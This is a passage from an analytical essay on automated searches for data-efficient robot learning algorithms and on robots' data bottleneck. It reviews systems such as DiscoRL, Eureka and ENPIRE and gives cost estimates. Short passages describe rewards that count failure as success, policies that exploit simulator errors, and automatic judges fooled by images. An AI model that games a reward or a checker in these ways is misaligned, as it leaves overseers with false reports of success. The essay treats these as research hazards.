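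In the same year, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* whether a search could replace concepts that people had taken years to develop, such as the value function. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) gave a more convincing answer in *Nature* with a system called DiscoRL.

In DiscoRL, the learning rule is a neural network. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent to learn from. These targets are useless at first, because the network starts with random settings. Many agents use the same rule to learn, each in its own environment. The program then calculates which small change to the rule would have improved the agents' performance, and makes that change instead of trying a random mutation.

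The researchers developed one version of the DiscoRL rule on 57 Atari games and a second on 103 environments. They tested both on three unfamiliar games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, but reported no tests on robots. The rule matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and it improved as the researchers added more varied environments. Agents also learned to predict things nobody had specified, such as upcoming large rewards.

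The second DiscoRL rule doesn't outperform older methods in every setting. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used it to train much smaller agents that received lists of numbers instead of images. After 4 million steps, the rule did worse on average than DQN, a method from 2015, on four of six human-designed tasks. DQN is a close relative of DDQN, which learned EMPA's games far less efficiently than people did. The small agents differed greatly from those used to discover the rule, so this doesn't refute the earlier results.

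Gaspard also ran his own small search, using 16 games generated by random neural networks. The resulting rule did better than its untrained starting version on all 26 test games, including ten that the search hadn't used. DQN still beat it on all six human-designed tasks. Invented environments can therefore improve a learning rule, but this search was too small to show whether they could produce a competitive one.

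### Language models as inventors

Language models can propose more sensible changes than random mutation does because their training covers a lot of existing code and research. Li and colleagues divided reinforcement learning programs into five parts, including the part that estimates future reward. A language model first rewrote one part at a time, then several together. The tasks were all simulated and included walking, driving and moving objects.

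The search improved the scores on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain over the researchers' own basic programs was between 32 and 84 per cent, depending on the algorithm. The search also improved all nine of the stronger public programs it started from, but the median gain was only 2.6 per cent. Several of these gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Choosing the best of five finalists by their average score over three runs also favours programs that scored well by chance.

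Many of the changes were already known, such as a way to limit the effect of unusually large errors, which 16 of the 17 winning programs for one algorithm used. Li and colleagues believe that another change, which adjusts how cautiously a program estimates future reward as training continues, was new for that algorithm. They tried four winning programs on other tasks, and three improved results on most of those tasks. The fourth did badly because it changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of steps that suited only its original task.

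Every program in the final comparison practised for the same number of steps, so a program with a higher score learned more from the same amount of data. The scores don't measure how much less data a program would need to reach a given level, but small gains over strong programs give no reason to expect a hundredfold reduction.

Automated research can also search for a better reward without changing the learning rule. In Eureka, a 2023 system, a language model writes a reward as computer code, a simulated robot trains with it, and the model revises the code based on the results. A successor, DrEureka, also chooses how to vary the simulation so that the policy is more likely to work on a real robot. A good reward can reduce the practice a robot needs, much as Marblestone suspects inherited rewards do for animals. However, Han and colleagues warn that a new reward might count failure as success,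 so researchers need a separate measure of whether the robot did the task.

### Searching with real robots

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) moved the search from simulation to eight two-armed robots. For each task, people first helped AI coding agents automate resetting the scene and detecting success. The success detector for one task needed only a few minutes of labelled examples. The agents then read research papers, edited the training code, ran the robots and studied the failures. They also copied successful changes from one another.

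One of the tasks was to insert pins into holes 4 millimetres wide. The agents took more than an hour and a half to reach a nearly perfect success rate with one robot, and about 40 minutes with eight, or 5.3 hours of robot time in total. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into position, using eight robots reduced the time from about five hours to two but increased total robot time from five hours to 16. Extra robots made the search faster but less efficient, partly because the agents spent more time reading each other's work.

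These results show that an automated search can improve a robot's policy directly on hardware. The success rates allow up to eight retries, so they overstate how often a robot would succeed on the first attempt. The agents found ways to train particular skills, not a general learning rule. Their notes on what they had learned from inserting pins did help with inserting graphics cards. This is a form of transfer between searches, but the two tasks are very similar.

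People still set the goal in these projects. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an agent that did most of the detailed work in 14 rounds of experiments on four-legged walking, while a person chose the general direction.

### What a search might cost

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that repeating evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations, her figure for all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history. DiscoRL used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours, according to Gaspard. If each core performed about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, roughly its maximum speed, the total was about 3 × 10²² operations, a few million trillion times fewer than Cotra's estimate. DiscoRL also achieved far less than evolution did, so the comparison doesn't show how much computation it would take to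 find a human-level learner. But it does show that a useful learning rule can be found with far less computation than evolution used.

A directed search has several advantages over evolution. It can measure learning directly, while an animal's survival also depends on disease, weather and luck. Researchers can start with algorithms that already work and calculate which changes should help. They can also stop testing poor candidates early. Li and colleagues estimate that testing 230 programs in full would have taken about 1,330 hours on a graphics processor. Giving most programs a short test and only the best a full one reduced this to about 87 hours.

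Short tests can reject good candidates, though, because a learner that spends its first attempts building a world model might initially look worse than one that starts improving its movements immediately. Cotra's estimate also leaves out the resources needed to provide an environment. Evolution had the real world, but a search needs simulations or robots.

Suppose a search tests 1,000 learning rules on 20 tasks, with 100 trials per task, and runs every test three times to reduce the effect of luck:

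1,000 × 20 × 100 × 3 = 6 million trials.

If each trial takes 30 seconds, the search needs 50,000 hours of robot time. The table shows how this total changes if the rules learn more slowly or if only the best 20 are tested on a real robot.

| Search | Physical trials | Robot time | Time with 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 rules, 100 trials per task | 6 million | 50,000 hours | 3 weeks |
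| All 1,000 rules, 10,000 trials per task | 600 million | 5 million hours | Nearly 6 years |
| Simulation first, then the best 20 rules with 100 trials per task | 120,000 | 1,000 hours | 10 hours |

Searching for a very efficient learner takes less time than searching for an inefficient one, because each candidate can be tested in a few trials. Even the first search in the table needs a tenth as much time as people spent recording GEN-1's training data. The simulated part of the third search would take 50 hours at 2,000 trials a minute, which is plausible because Eureka ran thousands of simulated trials a minute.

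These figures leave out repairs, resets and pretraining. If each learning rule needs its own pretrained model, the search must train 1,000 large models, even if they all use the same recordings. Computing power could then cost more than robot time. Small models would be cheaper, but the rule that works best for them may not work best for a large one.

Small improvements are also expensive to detect. Suppose one rule produces a policy that succeeds with probability *p*, and another produces one that succeeds with probability *q*. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, each policy needs about

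n = 7.8 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

test trials. To distinguish success rates of 50 and 80 per cent, that is about 36 trials, or 18 minutes at 30 seconds each. To distinguish 80 from 82 per cent, it is about 6,000 trials, or 50 hours. Real robots can therefore confirm a breakthrough quickly, but they are a slow way to guide a search that advances in small steps.

### Can a computer replace the physical tests?

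Inference Magazine objects that fast progress in automated AI research might not carry over to robots. It argues that researchers can test a better AI researcher entirely on a computer, but that testing a better learning algorithm for robots requires expensive real-world feedback. It accepts that automated researchers could reduce this cost by building better simulators.

*ENPIRE* provides evidence for both sides. All three coding agents it compared solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed with a real robot, where friction and the robot's movements were less predictable. The third succeeded after a few hours, so testing on a real robot didn't make the search impractical. Xiao and colleagues still describe access to robots, rather than computing power, as the main limit on their method.

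A simulator that looks accurate may also become less reliable when a search relies on it, because the search keeps whatever scores well, including policies that exploit the simulator's mistakes. Han and colleagues note that an image of a grasp may not show whether the object is slipping. If a world model and an automatic judge depend on images, both can classify a failed grasp as successful. Force or touch sensors could reveal the mistake, but only if the researchers know to look for it.

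Recorded data avoids some of these problems because it comes from real objects. Researchers can give two learning rules the same recordings and compare the policies they produce, without using a robot for training. But a recording can't show what would have happened if the robot had moved differently. It also can't test how well a learner chooses what to try next, and choosing well was essential to EMPA's success. Han and colleagues therefore recommend a second comparison, in which each learner collects its own data within the same limits.

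The cheapest plan is to use simulations and recordings to choose a few learning rules, then test those on robots. The robot tests would keep researchers from adopting a rule that works only in simulation, but the first step could still eliminate a rule that would have worked on a real robot. That risk is probably greatest for skills that depend on touch, which simulators and recordings capture least well.

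A reader of Inference Magazine's essay replies that a true intelligence explosion would produce an AI system that could learn to operate an unfamiliar robot as quickly as people do. On this view, nobody needs to search separately for robot algorithms, because a sufficiently general AI system could control the robot. However, this assumes that the search for a general learner has already succeeded and that the learner's skill would transfer from digital tasks to physical ones.

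### How well AI agents do research

Human researchers have already made learning algorithms more data-efficient. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis of Atari games in which the data needed for a given score halved every 10 to 18 months. At that rate, cutting the data needed a thousandfold would take about 8 to 15 years. If automated researchers worked ten times as fast, it would take about 10 to 18 months. Both estimates hold only if progress doesn't slow as researchers use up the easier ideas, and if a trend from video games applies to robots.

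They also assume that AI agents can do the whole job. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus credits for running experiments. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading AI conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, one of the agents' papers scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

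The agents did nearly all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their first ideas were similar to the human researchers', but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automatic reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of rethinking their approach.

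A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems with one of the questions. Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which might do better. Their method also shows a weakness in Inference Magazine's contrast, because a computer can't yet fully test an AI researcher either. Judging the open-ended research took experts who had spent months on the same questions.

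Agents do better at research when they have a fixed metric to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples, including a search for faster ways to train a small language model, in which agents reportedly beat the human baseline. Sample efficiency can also serve as a metric, so an agent looking for a learning rule that needs fewer trials wouldn't have to decide what makes research interesting. Someone would still have to choose good tasks and notice when the score was misleading. The agent would also have to persist with a promising rule after poor early results, something these agents did badly.

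How much this matters depends on what robots' algorithms lack. If they need a better combination of known parts, such as a world model, planned exploration and suitable rewards, agents may already be able to run much of the search. If they need an idea that nobody has had, there is much less evidence that agents could find it. The search in *RLDISCOVER* could change only the parts of a program that people had marked. DiscoRL's search was less constrained, but discovering one version took about 34 billion steps of game play, which would take a robot making ten decisions a second about 108 years.

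## Whether a more efficient learner would end the shortage of robot data

If the search succeeded, a company would have a program that could learn a new skill from as little practice as a person needs, but the program would still have to get that practice somewhere. If automated researchers had developed it on digital tasks, the company would have very few records of people laying pipes or changing bed sheets. Forethought calls this a problem of *coverage*, meaning that the data for some skills is missing altogether. It expects companies to fill most of the gap within months.

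### From digital tasks to physical work

Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer to new domains much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's algorithm, for example, succeeded at both chess and Go. Researchers developed the network design behind today's language models for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. The most extreme example is human learning, which evolved while our ancestors hunted on the savanna but also lets people learn string theory.

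Companies would also have an advantage over evolution because they could test whether a learner suits modern work, whereas human learning evolved without such a test. They could develop a learner on some digital tasks, such as mathematics and programming, then check whether it quickly learns very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or a government's IT system. They could include a few physical tasks in the check and repeat the process until the learner did well on every task in it.

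These examples show that an algorithm can work in a new domain, but not that it needs little data there. AlphaZero played 40 million games of chess against itself and had to play a new set of games to learn Go. Robot developers who adopted the design behind language models still needed hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded movement. An algorithm's sample efficiency may transfer less well than its ability to learn.

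Learning rules found by automated search don't always transfer well to new tasks. One of Li and colleagues' winning programs did badly on other tasks because its behaviour depended on fixed numbers of steps. Forethought expects algorithms to transfer well only if they don't look highly specialised, but this kind of dependence is easy to miss until someone tests the program on other tasks.

### Three hundred years of recordings

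Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI systems would have 300 years' worth of experience within four months. At 2,000 working hours a year, each person would record about 667 hours in four months, for a total of 667,000. That is 333 working years, so the estimate is right if it counts working years. The 667,000 hours, all from a single job, would be a third more than all the data behind GEN-1. Covering 100 jobs would take 100,000 people.

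The recordings would contain plenty of rare events. Something that happens to a worker once in ten years would appear about 33 times. But they would cover 1,000 separate four-month periods, so they would seldom show a worker's mistake causing a breakdown a year later. Forethought accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI system would have to shadow the only person who does that job.

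Companies might also refuse to share recordings that reveal their trade secrets. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay them more than the secrets are worth, or train a separate system for each company that its competitors couldn't use. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

Reed is less hopeful about recordings. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and helping the AI system when it gets stuck. He suspects that researchers would need months of data to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that such delays would add up to years. The article also says that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. This objection is weaker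 against a future learner, since one as good as a person could presumably learn from the same messy experience that people do.

A more basic problem is what the camera leaves out. For office work, a recording of the screen shows nearly everything the worker saw, and a record of keys and mouse movements would add nearly everything they did. Video of a hand is much less complete. Suppose someone holds a glass of mass *m* still between a finger and thumb, each pressing with force N. If μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the glass stays up as long as

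2μN ≥ mg

For a 300-gram glass and a coefficient of friction of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 3 newtons. A slight knock would make the glass slip at 3 newtons but not at 10, yet the two grips would look the same on video. The fingers push equally in opposite directions, so the extra force moves nothing. A learner can estimate the total force on an object from how it accelerates, but it can't see how hard the fingers squeeze unless something visibly bends.

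Apprentices watching an expert have the same problem, and they solve it by trying the job themselves. A robot could likewise use video to learn what to do and its own practice to learn how hard to press. Dreamer 4 gives this plan some support, since its world model needed recorded actions for only a small part of its video. But that video was of Minecraft, where objects don't slip. So Forethought's recordings could greatly reduce the practice a robot needs, but the robot would still have to touch things to learn how they feel.

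### A human learner without a human body

People are Forethought's best evidence that a learning algorithm can transfer to very different tasks. But evolution shaped human learning in animals that ran, climbed and threw, and people applied it to algebra only much later. A program developed on algebra and computer code would have to transfer from abstract tasks to physical ones. That could be harder, because digital tasks may not require a learner to cope with worn joints, delayed signals or objects that break. People have also designed much of modern physical work around themselves, with handles that fit hands and stairs that fit legs, so their success at it is weaker evidence of transfer.

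It is also unclear what would count as the human learning algorithm. A program could use the same procedure as people to improve its movements but lack their priors, which include inherited stepping patterns, reflexes and perhaps a general sense of whether an attempt is going well. Nobody has seen that procedure work without those priors. EMPA explored so effectively partly because it could already consider the right kinds of rules. With a badly matched set of rules, it might have explored just as well and learned little. Human learning therefore shows that an algorithm combined with suitable priors can learn motor skills quickly, and Forethought's learner would need both.

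A robot needs priors for its own body, though, not a human one, and its makers already know the lengths of its limbs and the strength of its motors. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained small models of robots' bodies from two to three hours of random movement. Visitors to the London exhibition managed to use an extra thumb that evolution hadn't prepared them for. A company could also copy what one robot learned about its body to every robot of the same design.

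Priors about objects may be harder to replace. Any robot that does housework must handle wet plates and tangled sheets, whatever its shape, and mathematics and computer code contain very little about either. If people inherit or slowly acquire such priors, a digital learner would start without them, however good its learning procedure. Its first physical skills might then need far more data than later ones.

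### Data that does not exist

Reed argues that most tasks have effectively no relevant data, so even a huge gain in sample efficiency wouldn't help. He asks how well AI systems would program if the internet had never existed, and thinks we are in that position for most other work. The internet has plenty of writing about how to do things but few records of anyone doing them. He compares learning from this writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

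The comparison suits robots well. A reader can learn from a recipe to knead dough until it is smooth, but not how the dough resists the hand. Reed gives winning a knife fight as an example of a task without useful records.

He also doubts that simulations can supply the missing data. Automated researchers couldn't tell whether a simulation was accurate if they didn't yet understand the task. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. And some data depends on what people want, which nobody knows until they choose.

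This last reason applies less to robots than to a company planning a new product, because much of what a robot has to learn is physics. If nobody has recorded how a certain drawer sticks, the robot can pull it and find out. Reed partly accepts this, since he lists robotics as a way for AI systems to reach problems that text doesn't capture. Efficiency then matters a great deal, because it determines how long the robot takes to create the data it lacks. At 30 seconds per attempt, a learner that needs 50 attempts finishes in 25 minutes, while one that needs 10,000 takes about 83 hours and may wear out the drawer.

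In the ENPIRE experiments by Xiao and colleagues, coding agents practised on real robots and developed policies for tasks such as cutting a zip tie, with a 99 per cent success rate, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 463*. The tasks suited this approach because the robots could retry them easily and a program could recognise success. But being able to act is not always enough. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes BuilderBench, a simulated test in which an AI agent has to learn to control a robot and build structures from blocks. Agents based on strong language models could gather data by acting, but they used it poorly and failed the hard tasks, which required them to form and test hypotheses.

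Reed's objection is strongest where a robot's mistakes during practice could hurt someone. A robot can drop plastic cups all day as it learns to handle them, but it can't risk dropping frail patients while it learns to lift them. Transformer cites a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which safety and practical limits stretched the learning over decades, while AlphaZero mastered chess in hours. A robot in a home also needs information that practice can't provide, such as which papers the owner considers rubbish. It could ask the owner, as a human cleaner would.

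Reed also thinks researchers would need a varied set of real problems, like the one evolution had, to judge a learner that improves on the job. With 100 robots, they could run a limited version of this test in about ten hours, trying 20 promising learning rules on 20 tasks. But a learner might do well on those tasks and fail at others, such as handling wet laundry. Reed could then be right that companies have to deploy robots widely to find out what their learner can't do, which would delay progress but not prevent it. According to Transformer, the two sides disagree mostly about timing, with sceptics' estimates ranging from five years to 20 or more.

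### Operating robots as people do

The reader who commented on Inference Magazine's essay suggests avoiding most of this by letting an advanced AI system operate existing robots remotely, as people can after hours of practice. Robotics would then be no harder than teleoperation.

*The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay on LessWrong, argues at greater length that an AI system able to do all remote work would already have mastered spatial reasoning, real-time control and learning on the job, and so could become passable with most machines in a few hours and proficient in months. The claim is partly true by definition, because the essay counts teleoperation as remote work. An AI system that could replace every accountant and programmer might still be bad at operating a crane.

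Both versions also use learning times from people who have moved their own arms for decades. The AI system would need a substitute for that experience, but acquiring it might not take long. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours, which 1,000 robots running continuously could match in about four days. This assumes that the system could combine what the robots learned, and that experience gathered in parallel teaches as much as experience that builds on itself over years.

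The argument also assumes that the learner can act fast enough to control a robot. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested how well general-purpose language models from Anthropic and other companies could do this. Balancing a legged robot by controlling its joints directly would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Even when the researchers paused the simulation to give the models time, none could make a humanoid stand up from a collapsed position. With a simulated arm, which doesn't have to balance, the models completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks.

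People don't control every motor of a teleoperated robot either. They specify where the arm should go, and a controller in the robot drives the motors. π0.7 takes a new observation two or three times a second, so a language model that planned short movements in the same way would be only about 5 to 15 times too slow. The models in the tests did much better when they supervised a pretrained policy, though on familiar tasks they all did worse than that policy alone. On three new tasks that the policy could never do, the best models sometimes succeeded. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds general-purpose agents good enough for tasks that depend mostly on planning. But a model that supervises a pretrained policy still depends on the robot data used to train that policy, so this arrangement reduces only the need for new data.

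The argument also requires a system that improves over hours of practice, but these models learned mainly from their last few steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did well after one practice run on an easy course that the models had to plan entirely in advance, but it never succeeded on a harder course, even after 20 runs. When Berman and colleagues removed most of the models' record of a task in progress, performance usually changed very little, so the models can't have been using it much. One way around a short memory is to save successful programs. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a system that keeps useful pieces of code for later tasks, such as one that selects good grasps.

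Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, thinks the old limits are "starting to melt away" with newer models such as Fable and Astra, though he says robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems. These results don't refute the reader's comment, which is about a much more capable system, but they show how much would have to improve.

Teleoperators often manage with little sensory information beyond camera images. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* points out that people who have lost an arm can farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and gives almost no sense of touch. Robots' existing hands may also be better than they seem. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of household challenges, such as using a key to open a door, and expected robots to need years to complete them, according to Scientific American. Within months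 Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them using cameras and simple grippers, according to the LessWrong essay. The essay says machines still haven't mastered some jobs, such as fitting bundles of loose wires. The people with hooks also had years to learn how objects behave, and some of them did part of that learning with a hand that could feel.

Finally, even an AI system that learned efficiently could only operate the robots that exist. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra says companies are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and thinks the robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough, partly because they need too many repairs. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots. Factories already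 have millions of industrial arms, which an AI system could use sooner, but these are fixed in place.

A shortage of robots is different from a shortage of data. Ten thousand robots would be far too few to do the world's housework, but they could match GEN-1's half a million hours of data by working 50 hours each. They would first have to be useful enough for someone to put them to work, and a better learner or operator could make the biggest difference at that stage.

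### Less data, but not none

A learner that needs less data for each new skill might barely reduce the total. If G is the number of hours of general training, *n* is the number of skills and *d* is the hours of data for each skill, then

total = G + *nd*

With GEN-1's figures of 500,000 hours of general data and one hour per task, learning 1,000 tasks would take 501,000 hours of data. A learner that adapted to each task 100 times as efficiently would save only 990 hours. If it also needed 100 times less general data, the total would fall to 5,010 hours, which 100 people could record in less than two weeks of full-time work. Most of the possible saving is therefore in what a robot learns before it meets a new task, which resembles what a person gets from inheritance and childhood.

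Even a robot with a perfect learning algorithm would have to collect some facts about its surroundings. It can't know which cupboard holds the cups in an unfamiliar kitchen, or how slippery the floor is today, until it looks or takes a step. Collecting these facts may take only seconds, but the robot has to do it again in every home.

Showing that a robot is reliable also takes data, and the amount doesn't depend on how quickly the robot learned. If a robot fails with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of completing *n* independent attempts without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls below 5 per cent once *n* reaches about 3/*p*. A company that wants to be 95 per cent confident of fewer than one failure in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, which take 25 hours at 30 seconds each. For one in a million, it needs about 3 million attempts, or 25,000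 hours. Robots could complete many of these attempts during paid work in which mistakes do little harm, but success at packing boxes would be poor evidence that a robot can safely lift a patient.
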